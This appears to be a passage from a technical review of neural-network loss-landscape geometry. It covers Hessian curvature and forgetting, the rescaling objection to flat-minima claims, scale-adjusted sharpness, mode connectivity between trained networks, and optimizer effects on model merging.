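The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature $\lambda_i$. If a move puts a share $q_i$ of its squared length along the $i$-th eigenvector, its directional curvature is

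$$\kappa = \sum_i q_i \lambda_i, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

So $\kappa$ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and the kind of move determines the weights.

A random move favours no direction, so with $n$ weights each share averages $1/n$. The expected damage from a random move of length $r$ is therefore

$$\frac{r^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) proves the same formula for the degradation of a trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. It uses the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. The Fisher matrix is built from gradients of the model's log-probabilities and equals the Hessian if the model matches its data exactly. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, the expected damage is $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$.

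The most damaging weight change of length $r$ lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, and raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}r^2\lambda_{\max}$. *PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) proves that this is an upper limit on forgetting for small changes, apart from a term of order $r^3$. For methods that can change the weights only within a chosen subspace, it replaces $\lambda_{\max}$ in the limit with the highest curvature inside that subspace, which can be far smaller. The paper also shows that this curvature is small whenever changes within the subspace barely affect the network's outputs on the old data.

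Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce a loss other than the pretraining loss, so the change is neither random nor deliberately harmful. The damage depends on $\kappa(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. The Hessian in $\kappa(\Delta)$ is that of the pretraining loss. The path training took doesn't affect $\kappa(\Delta)$, because $\Delta$ is the straight line between the two sets of weights.

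Methods that find "flat" minima can therefore minimize different quantities. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) defines worst-direction sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance, and average-direction sharpness as the mean rise over random directions. The paper proves that, as the distance shrinks, minimizing worst-direction sharpness selects the solution with the smallest top Hessian eigenvalue, while minimizing average-direction sharpness selects the one with the smallest Hessian trace. Minimizing a third measure, the rise along the gradient, selects the solution whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is lowest.

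Researchers can measure all of these curvatures without writing out the Hessian. The product of the Hessian and a direction $v$ is approximately

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon},$$

which takes two gradient calculations. For a $v$ of length one, multiplying the result by $v$ again gives the curvature along $v$. Averaging over random directions and multiplying by $n$ estimates the trace, and the Lanczos algorithm uses repeated products to find the extreme eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this approach on models with up to about 120 billion weights.

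### An example with 100 weights

Take two networks with 100 weights each, both at a minimum. Network A has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.1, so its trace is 109.9. Network B has 100 eigenvalues of 2, so its trace is 200. A move of length 0.1 has the following costs:

| Move of length 0.1 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average | 0.0055 | 0.010 |
| Worst direction | 0.5 | 0.010 |
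| Flattest direction | 0.0005 | 0.010 |

Network A is nearly twice as robust to random noise as network B, but its worst-case damage is 50 times as large. The damage to A also varies widely around its average. The median random move does only about 0.003 of damage to A, but about one random move in six damages A more than B.

Which network forgets less after fine-tuning depends on the direction of the update. If a share $q$ of the update's squared length lies along A's steep direction, the damage to A is $0.005 \times (0.1 + 99.9q)$. This exceeds the damage to B once $q$ passes 1.9%, when the update is 82 degrees away from the steep direction. At $q = 10\%$, the damage to A is five times the damage to B. A noise test that correctly ranks the two networks' robustness to noise could therefore easily misrank them for fine-tuning.

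Large networks are more like A than B. Springer and colleagues note that the Hessians of large networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and very many near zero. They also measured the Fisher matrix on safe responses to harmful requests and found that its eigenvalues fell off sharply. In a network with billions of weights, a random change has almost no overlap with the few high-curvature directions, but a fine-tuning update can have much more.

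### When flatness predicts robustness by definition

The claim that flatter basins resist perturbation is nearly true by definition if the perturbation is small and flatness means low curvature in its direction. For two weight changes of the same length, the formula predicts less damage from the one with lower directional curvature. An experiment with this result mainly confirms that the changes were small enough for the formula to work.

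The statement becomes an empirical claim when flatness is measured in directions or at distances other than those of the weight change, for example when the trace is used to predict forgetting or the top eigenvalue to predict damage from noise. Such predictions can fail even when the loss is exactly quadratic, as with networks A and B. Similarly, the limit that the learning rate sets on the top eigenvalue doesn't guarantee low curvature along a later fine-tuning update. Another problem is that rescaling a network's weights can change its eigenvalues without changing its outputs.

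The damage also depends on how far the weights move. If one optimizer halves the curvature along the fine-tuning update but the weights then move 1.5 times as far, the damage goes up by 12.5%. Anyone who attributes a difference in forgetting to flatness therefore has to report how far each model's weights moved.

Even a measure based on the finished update can fail. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets. For each resulting update $\Delta$, they calculated an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix. They estimated this score in a randomly chosen lower-dimensional space. After full fine-tuning, datasets that made the models more harmful, including one of bad medical advice, generally had higher scores than benign ones. One exception was a set of 100 instruction-following examples selected for their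 gradients. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, so a Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning predicts harm less reliably.

### Large moves and changing curvature

Real weight changes are often too large for the expansion to be accurate. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-weight language model while rounding its weights at each step. The rounding error was 16% of the length of the weight vector at 4 bits and 70% at 1 bit. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) compares predicted and actual changes in loss at points between a language model's original and quantized weights. The second-order prediction was more accurate for smaller weight changes, and the gradient term alone was quite accurate at a hundredth of the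 full distance or less.

This last result is a problem for the formula that omits the gradient. The gradient term shrinks in proportion to the distance, but the curvature term shrinks with its square, so the gradient term dominates over a short enough distance unless it is exactly zero. For example, with a gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 2 along the move, the gradient term is a tenth of the curvature term at a distance of 0.1 and ten times as large at 0.001. The formula is accurate only if the move is long enough for the curvature term to outweigh the gradient term and short enough for the curvature to stay roughly constant, and there may be no such distance.

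When the curvature does change along the line, higher-order terms matter, and the quadratic prediction can be too high or too low. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) examined three image networks after training with gradient descent. Near the minimum, the loss along the gradient grew more slowly than a quadratic, and the expansion held only in a very small region. Over longer distances, they found a small sharp well inside a large flat one. Suppose the loss along A's steep direction were $0.01 \ln\cosh(100w)$ instead of $50w^2$. Its curvature at the minimum would still be 100, but a move of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.093, less than a fifth of the predicted 0.5. Watts and colleagues found that the expansion usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, which fits this pattern. But it can also underestimate the damage. In the toy network $w_1w_2$,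 the loss rises slightly along a direction that has zero curvature at the minimum.

The network that best withstands small weight changes may not be the best for large ones. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers either with random noise on the weights or with SAM, which computes each gradient after pushing the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss. They then added noise to the weights of the finished networks. At the lowest noise level, the best SAM network had 79.1% accuracy and the best noise-trained one had 77.7%. At the highest level, the figures were 53.6% and 61.4%. Both networks lost only about one percentage point at the lowest level, so SAM's lead there came from higher accuracy before the noise was added. They also found that SAM had trouble training with large pushes because its gradients became very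 small, so the loss surface doesn't fully explain the reversal.

Local predictions can also fail over the larger weight changes of fine-tuning. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tracked how strongly language models preferred the correct answer to a question over the best wrong one. They added small changes to the weights during fine-tuning and built a linear model of the effects. On new small changes, its predictions had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured effects in the main tests, which covered models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. But five predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any used to validate the linear model. Su and Zhang prove that more precise local measurements can't solve this in general, because two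 smooth systems can agree in value and in any chosen number of derivatives near the start, yet behave differently further away.

### Gradients, negative curvature and links between layers

Quantization researchers disagree about whether the gradient can be ignored. Some methods round a few weights at a time and adjust the rest to compensate. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) finds that in Llama3-8B these adjustments together move the weights far enough from their original values that the gradient is no longer negligible. *SignRoundV2* (2025) also rejects the assumption that the gradient is near zero when quantization causes a large loss. But *C-PTQ* (2026), which quantizes models that handle both images and text, reports negligible benefit from keeping the gradient term. These findings can all be true, because a gradient may be tiny at the original weights and large at partly quantized ones.

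Whether a model is at a minimum also depends on the data on which its loss is measured. Granziol and Juarev found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights when measuring its loss on Wikipedia text. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in that direction, so the model was not at a minimum for that text. The estimate is rough, since it used ten Lanczos steps and 64-token passages, and OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. *HessFormer* (2025) offers a clearer comparison using Pythia, a family of models whose training data are public. The negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample of those data but remained on a dataset the model had not been trained on. Negative eigenvalues also cancel positive ones in the trace, so a trace near zero doesn't show that every direction is flat.

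A common shortcut is to estimate the damage from each layer separately and add it up, as Liu and colleagues do in their theory of fine-tuning. This ignores curvature that links changes in different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested the shortcut by multiplying random directions by the full Hessian and by a version without the links between layers. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, removing the links caused an average error 94% as large as the full Hessian's result. The links can matter a great deal for fine-tuning, which changes all the layers together, but they don't affect the expected damage from independent noise, which depends only on the trace.

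### Fine-tuning paths that depend on the starting point

The expansion treats the move $\delta$ as fixed, but in fine-tuning $\delta$ depends on the starting weights. Two pretrained models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings will move in different directions and over different distances. Watts and colleagues therefore describe curvature along the update as a property of the pretrained model and its fine-tuning together. One model can have lower curvature along its update than another because the loss surface around it is flatter, because its update happens to avoid high-curvature directions, or both.

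An update can also turn towards steep directions after starting out perpendicular to them. Take two weights $x$ and $y$ that start at zero, a pretraining loss of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$ and a fine-tuning loss of $-x + cxy$. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has no component along $y$, the only direction that can do damage. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, $x$ grows at first like the training time $t$. The term $cxy$ then pushes $y$ to about $-\frac{1}{2}ct^2$, and the damage is about

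$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4.$$

Doubling a short training time multiplies this damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove more generally that early damage grows at least as fast as $t^4$ if the fine-tuning loss bends the path into steep directions in this way. They assume the model starts at an exact optimum for the behaviour. They test experimentally whether curvature is concentrated in a few directions and whether overlap with those directions predicts harm, but they do not test the fourth-power rate.

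The proof also covers only plain gradient descent with very small steps, while most fine-tuning uses Adam or a similar method. Su and Zhang found that this difference matters for local predictions. With SGD, the effect of a small weight change stayed proportional to the size of the change throughout the fine-tuning run, but with Adam it stopped being proportional after about ten steps.

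## Why measured flatness depends on the scale of the weights

A change of 0.1 is small for a weight of 10 but can reduce a weight of 0.1 to zero, so a network can look flat or sharp depending on the size of its weights. Researchers first encountered this problem when debating whether flat minima generalize better, but it has different consequences for robustness to weight changes.

### The claim that flat minima generalize

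Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region can be rounded with little change in error, so they take few bits to describe. A network with a short description is simple, and the principle of minimum description length predicts that simple networks generalize well.

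Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues gave the claim new support in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but the large-batch networks had test accuracies 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower. The large-batch networks were also roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp, measured by the highest loss in a small box around the solution. The box let each weight $w$ move by up to $\epsilon(|w| + 1)$, which is nearly the same distance for all weights much smaller than 1.

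### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, attacked the step from flatness to generalization. The toy network with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$ is enough to show the problem. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ make the same predictions on all data, old or new. On the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

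with eigenvalues $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and 0. The largest curvature is therefore 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$. The two points generalize equally well, so a measure that rates one 50 times as sharp as the other can't be a reliable guide to generalization.

Larger networks can be rescaled in the same way. Many use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so one can multiply all the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those of the next by $\alpha$ without changing the network's outputs. Curvatures within the first layer then fall by a factor of $\alpha^2$, and those within the second rise by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue at any minimum as large as one likes, unless the Hessian is zero.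 In deeper networks it can raise many eigenvalues at once. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't solve the problem, because that volume is infinite around every minimum of such a network, except degenerate ones where a layer's weights are all zero.

The objection also applies to language models. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists pairs of transformer matrices that can trade scale in this way. For example, doubling the query matrix in an attention layer and halving the key matrix leaves every attention score unchanged. The value and output matrices are another such pair.

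Two optimizers can also stop at different points on the same curve. Suppose training starts at $(2, 0.1)$ and takes very small steps. Gradient descent keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant and ends near $(2.06, 0.49)$. Sign descent keeps $w_1 - w_2$ constant and ends near $(2.33, 0.43)$. Both solutions compute the same function, but sharpness, measured as the largest curvature, is 26% higher for sign descent (5.61) than for gradient descent (4.46).

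### Matching the measure to the weight change

The rescaling objection weakens flatness as a predictor of generalization, but the points $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ do differ in robustness to some weight changes. Fixed-size noise does about 50 times as much damage at $(10, 0.1)$ as at $(1, 1)$. If the noise is instead proportional to each weight, the weights become $w_1(1 + z_1)$ and $w_2(1 + z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random relative errors. Their product is $w_1w_2(1 + z_1)(1 + z_2)$, and the damage is the same at both points because $w_1w_2$ is the same.

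Two more cases come from further training. Suppose the new task's loss is the product $w_1w_2$. The table shows how much training on this task raises the original loss, with $\eta = 0.001$ for both optimizers.

| Weight change | Damage at (1, 1) | Damage at (10, 0.1) | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.001 on each weight | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| Noise of 0.1% of each weight | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |
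| First Adam step | 0.000002 | 0.00005 | 25 |
| First SGD step | 0.000002 | 0.005 | 2,500 |

Adam's first step moves both weights by 0.001, whatever their size. At $(10, 0.1)$, this is 0.01% of the large weight and 1% of the small one. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so SGD moves the small weight by 0.01, a tenth of its size, and does far more damage than Adam.

A flatness measure that lets every weight move by the same amount better matches the early steps of Adam fine-tuning. The match is less exact later, when Adam's steps differ in size from weight to weight. AdamW's weight decay differs from these steps because it shrinks each weight in proportion to its size.

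Kim tested how much scale matters by rescaling matrix pairs in a partly trained transformer with 124 million weights and then resuming training. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 3.78 higher than in a run without the rescaling. Periodically restoring the matrices in each pair to equal size brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of that run. This shows that scale can affect later training even when it has almost no effect on the model's current predictions. The experiment did not test whether scale affects forgetting.

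Quantization needs a different noise scale from Adam. Many quantizers give each row of a matrix its own scale, set by the largest weight in the row. Doubling the whole row doubles the gaps between the available values, so the relative errors stay the same. But within a row, the gaps are equally wide for large and small weights. For example, suppose a row contains the weights 1 and 0.01, and the quantizer allows 15 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. The gap is about 0.14, so rounding leaves the 1 unchanged but turns the 0.01 into zero. Noise that imitates quantization should therefore be the same size for every weight in a row and proportional to the row's largest weight.

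Rescaling whole matrices doesn't affect this kind of quantization, but rescaling a single hidden unit can. Suppose someone multiplies the weights into a ReLU unit by 100 and divides the weights out of it by 100. The outgoing weights form a column of the next matrix, so each one shares a row, and therefore a scale, with weights from other units. After the division, the outgoing weights may all round to zero.

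### Scale-adjusted sharpness

The usual response to the rescaling objection is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, mainly used the version

$$S(w) = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho |w_i|} L(w + \delta) - L(w),$$

in which each weight can move by at most a fraction $\rho$ of its own size. If rescaling makes a weight ten times as large, the allowed movement also becomes ten times as large, so $S$ doesn't change. An average version uses random noise with standard deviation $\rho|w_i|$. For small $\rho$, it equals

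$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\,w_i^2.$$

In the toy network, the sum is $w_2^2w_1^2 + w_1^2w_2^2$, which is 2 everywhere on the curve.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance to rescaling as necessary but not sufficient for a measure to track generalization. A measure of robustness doesn't need this invariance. Adaptive sharpness rates the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ as equal, which is correct for noise proportional to each weight but wrong for an Adam step. Čović and colleagues used adaptive sharpness to compare image networks trained with Muon, SGD and Adam, so the ranking could be different under fixed-size noise.

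A scale-invariant definition of sharpness can also lose its invariance in practice. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* measures distance by how much the model's predictions change, so in theory its sharpness does not depend on the scale of the weights. The experiments, however, estimate only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, using the gradients on the training examples. Rescaling the layers changes the sharpness computed from this estimate, though much less than it changes ordinary sharpness.

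### Tests of flatness against generalization

Flatness was not a general predictor of test error, even after adjusting for the scale of the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness, which makes this adjustment, in 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but the better models were not consistently flatter, and by one version of the measure the flattest models tended to have the highest error. They also examined 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. On one set of unfamiliar examples, error ranged from 45% to 95% but had almost no correlation with sharpness.

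To rule out differences in training error as the cause, the researchers trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same kind of data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), flatter ones had lower test error. This relationship did not hold across different kinds of augmentation, and transformers showed no strong positive relationship between sharpness and test error even within one kind. Adaptive sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, especially among networks trained with the same kind of augmentation. These experiments support the claim that an optimizer's settings affect flatness, but cast doubt on the claim that flatness explains generalization.

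Theory also suggests that no single measure will work for all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear model whose effective weights are products $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. With a suitable scale adjustment, average sharpness equals the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. Low average sharpness therefore favours solutions with few nonzero weights, while low worst-case sharpness favours evenly spread ones. Which measure predicts generalization depends on which kind of solution the true one is.

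Wen, Li and Ma (2023) reached a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. In some settings, flatness provably implies generalization. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. Methods that seek flatness may fail in those settings, or they may still find a solution that generalizes well, in which case something besides flatness must explain their success.

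In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that better networks are often sharper. They trained image networks with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using the same ten sets of starting weights and data orders for each method. Their sharpness measures included two designed to withstand layer rescaling: the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines gradients with the weights, and relative flatness, which multiplies the last layer's curvature by the size of its weights. For one network on CIFAR-10, augmentation and SAM together raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 90.8%. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.032 to 5.6, and relative flatness, which is higher for sharper networks, rose from 35 to 4,971.

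Some researchers suggest that a sharper minimum can reflect a more finely drawn boundary between classes. In a small test, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Sharpness increased, although every network still classified all the test points correctly.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also moved the weights by small random amounts and recorded how much the loss changed, which is close to a direct robustness test. The loss changed thousands of times more in the network trained with augmentation and SAM than in the plain one. But the two networks were not compared at the same loss. The reported accuracies imply that the plain network fitted all its training images, while the other fitted about 97.7%. Cross-entropy loss and its curvature both approach zero as the probability a classifier assigns to the right answers approaches one, so the plain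 network's flatness may partly reflect its confidence on its training images.

Comparing the plain network with the one trained using SAM alone is fairer, because both fitted essentially all the training images. The SAM network was two to four times as sharp on the three measures and had 79.4% test accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, SAM alone improved accuracy while slightly reducing the Fisher–Rao norm. The results therefore refute a general rule that better networks are flatter, but they don't establish the opposite rule. Mason-Williams and colleagues left Adam and AdamW for later work and did not establish causation. They also warn that pooling networks trained at different learning rates or batch sizes can reverse a trend, which is a risk for any comparison of optimizers.

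### Flatness as a guarantee of robustness

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a simplified form of relative flatness that other researchers had used both as a training target and as a robustness certificate. A certificate of this kind promises that the loss will rise by no more than a set amount if the input changes by less than a calculated distance. The simplified measure is

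$$B = \|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|_2^2\,(1 - \|p\|_2^2),$$

where $W$ is the last layer's weight matrix, $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries, $h$ is the layer's input and $p$ lists the predicted probabilities. It is a valid upper limit on relative flatness, but Opazo found that neither use follows from this.

Part of the problem comes from another change to the weights that doesn't affect predictions. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ raises all the class scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but $B$ can grow without limit. Opazo shifted the rows of $W$ in 45 trained models to make $B$ 100 times as large. After a single training step that included $B$ in the objective, every shifted model made different predictions from its original. Subtracting the average row from $W$ before computing $B$ fixed this. In five ordinary image networks, the average row inflated $B$ by only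 10 to 12% early in training and by less later.

Such shifts change robustness to proportional noise but not to fixed-size noise, the reverse of rescaling. Take a classifier whose two scores equal its weights, 1 and −1. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9, which produce the same probabilities. The Hessian doesn't change, so fixed-size noise does the same damage. But small noise proportional to each weight does about 100 times as much, because the sum of the squared weights has risen from 2 to 202. Adjusting for scale therefore creates a difference between these two classifiers, even though it removes the one between $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$.

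The certificate has another error that would remain even if $B$ were exact. Its derivation drops the gradient term on the assumption that training has reached a minimum. But at a minimum the gradient is zero only on average over the training data, so individual examples can still have large gradients. Opazo constructed a case with three training examples in which the loss on one rose by more than 210 times the certified limit. In five trained image networks, when the last layer's input was changed by 0.1% of its length in the steepest direction, the omitted term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. Opazo's corrected limit keeps the gradient term and uses the largest distance between any two rows of $W$, which doesn't change when the same vector is added to every row.

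Opazo's certificate result concerns changes to inputs, but gradient cancellation matters for weight changes too. Near a minimum of the average pretraining loss, a small weight change can noticeably raise the loss on some texts and lower it on others while the average hardly moves. Low curvature of the average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps any particular ability.

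## Tests of whether separately trained networks share a basin

Curvature describes the loss surface around one solution. To find out whether two training runs reached the same region, researchers measure the loss between their solutions. The usual test follows the straight line

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$$

from one set of weights ($\alpha = 0$) to the other ($\alpha = 1$). The barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss at its two ends:

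$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L(\theta(\alpha)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

Two solutions with a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity ("mode" here means a low-loss solution). Some researchers measure the barrier using the error rate instead of the loss.

In the toy network with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$, whether two solutions share a basin depends on whether the path between them must be straight. The table compares the solution $(1, 1)$, whose largest curvature is 2, with three others.

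| Other solution | Barrier on the straight line | Lowest barrier on any path | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0.008 | 0 | 4.25 |
| (10, 0.1) | 2.05 | 0 | 100 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first two points lie on the same branch of the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ as $(1, 1)$, so a path along the curve has no barrier. Every path from that branch to $(-1, -1)$ crosses a point where $w_1 = 0$, and the loss there is 0.5.

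### Reordered hidden units and curved paths

A barrier can appear between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Suppose two networks each compute $|x|$ with two hidden ReLU units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, but the units are in opposite orders. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second, they average to zero, and the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Swapping the second network's units, along with their connections, removes the barrier.

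Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most SGD solutions have no barrier between them once their units are in a suitable order. A layer of 512 units has about $10^{1166}$ possible orderings, too many to try one by one. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three ways to search for a suitable order. The fastest makes the second network's weights as similar as possible to the first's, one layer at a time. With these methods they connected two independently trained ResNets, a common type of image network, with no barrier on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the barrier shrank but remained. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training seems to avoid such solutions, so connectivity depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

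*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that the loss barrier between separately trained networks nearly vanishes when they are wide enough, whether or not their neurons are reordered.

A curved path between two networks can keep accuracy high even when the straight line between them does not. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) joined two solutions by two straight segments that meet at a third set of weights. They trained this third set by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and adjusting the weights at the bend to lower the loss there. They connected a VGG-16 image network, trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with batches of 100, to six variants, including one trained with Adam and one with batches of 4,000. Accuracy stayed nearly as high along every path.

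*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) reports multi-dimensional regions of low loss joining many independently trained networks. If nearly all solutions are connected in this way, finding a curved low-loss path between two of them can't distinguish one optimizer's solutions from another's. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures loss along the straight line between solutions.

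### When two training runs become connected

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how early in training it is determined which basin a network will end up in. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order and image alterations. They counted the copies as connected if the error barrier between them was below two percentage points.

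When the copies separated at the very start, only a small network for handwritten digits passed the test. For the larger networks, error between the two solutions rose to the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, the copies became connected if they separated after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. On ImageNet, the figures were 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3, measured by test error. Giving late copies a full-length training run made no difference for the two CIFAR-10 networks, so those copies were not connected merely because they had less time to drift apart.

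This fits the short early phase of jumping between basins that Pascanu and colleagues describe. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that changing a newly initialized network by as little as 0.01% led to large barriers at the end of training. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. If an SGD run and an Adam run both began from random weights, a barrier between their solutions is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the optimizers, because two SGD runs with different data orders would often have one too.

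The optimizer affects how easily such runs end up in different basins. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits from the same starting weights with different data orders. For networks with four linear layers and the higher of two learning rates, the barrier in test error was 0.06 percentage points under SGD and 47.74 under Adam. At the lower rates, it was 0.02 under SGD and 0.07 under Adam. With eight layers, Adam's barrier was 73.78 points even at the lower rate, compared with 0.06 for SGD.

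The two optimizers' learning rates aren't directly comparable, so step size may explain some of this difference. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training cut Adam's barrier from 2.86 points to 0.23. This again suggests that the early steps determine the outcome.

### Effective noise scale and model merging

Model merging combines trained networks by averaging their weights, so it depends on what lies between them. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* (2026), Zhang, Theus and colleagues explain much of the variation in merging success by one quantity, the effective noise scale:

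$$S \propto \frac{\eta}{b\,(1-\mu)}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma.$$

This quantity extends the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/b$, to include momentum $\mu$ and the total variance of single-example gradients, $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, which data augmentation changes. When the data and augmentation are fixed, the researchers treat $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ as roughly constant and compare runs by $\eta/(b(1-\mu))$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $b = 128$ and $\mu = 0.9$, this is about 0.0078, and removing momentum divides it by ten.

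Weight decay doesn't appear in the formula, but it can alter the effective learning rate. Many networks contain normalization layers, which make the output independent of the overall scale of the weights before them. As those weights grow, their gradients shrink, and each step changes the network's function less. Weight decay limits this growth, which keeps the noise from shrinking.

For the main experiments, Zhang, Theus and colleagues trained a network at a constant learning rate and saved it at regular intervals. They trained two copies of each saved version separately while lowering the learning rate, then merged the copies by averaging their weights. They measured the gain, which is the merged network's test accuracy minus a single network's. They used SGD to train a simple fully connected network on street-number photographs, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and DenseNet-121 on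 TinyImageNet. The table gives median gains in percentage points for changes to one setting at a time.

| Setting changed | Data | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.01 or 0.2 | CIFAR-100 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Batch size, 256 or 16 | CIFAR-100 | almost none | +1.0 |
| Momentum, low or 0.9 | CIFAR-100 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Weight decay, other values or 0.0005 | TinyImageNet | +0.5 | +1.2 |

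The single networks in the learning-rate comparison had similar accuracy, about 75%, so better individual networks don't explain the larger gain. Data augmentation also helped merging. Weight decay had no clear effect on the fully connected network, which has no normalization layers.

Merging success first rises and then falls as noise increases. In CIFAR-100 experiments that varied learning rate and batch size together, a higher learning rate reduced the gain from merging for batches of 16 but increased it for batches of 128 or 256. Plotted against the effective noise scale, the results fell along a single curve with this shape. DenseNet-121 showed the same pattern.

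Larger learning rates and weight decay had similar benefits in a two-layer language model trained with AdamW. In another experiment, CLIP, a pretrained image model, was fine-tuned on satellite photographs at seven learning rates. The gain from merging rose almost in proportion to the learning rate, with a correlation of 0.981, and was four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. But the best merged model came from an intermediate rate, because the highest rate produced the worst single models.

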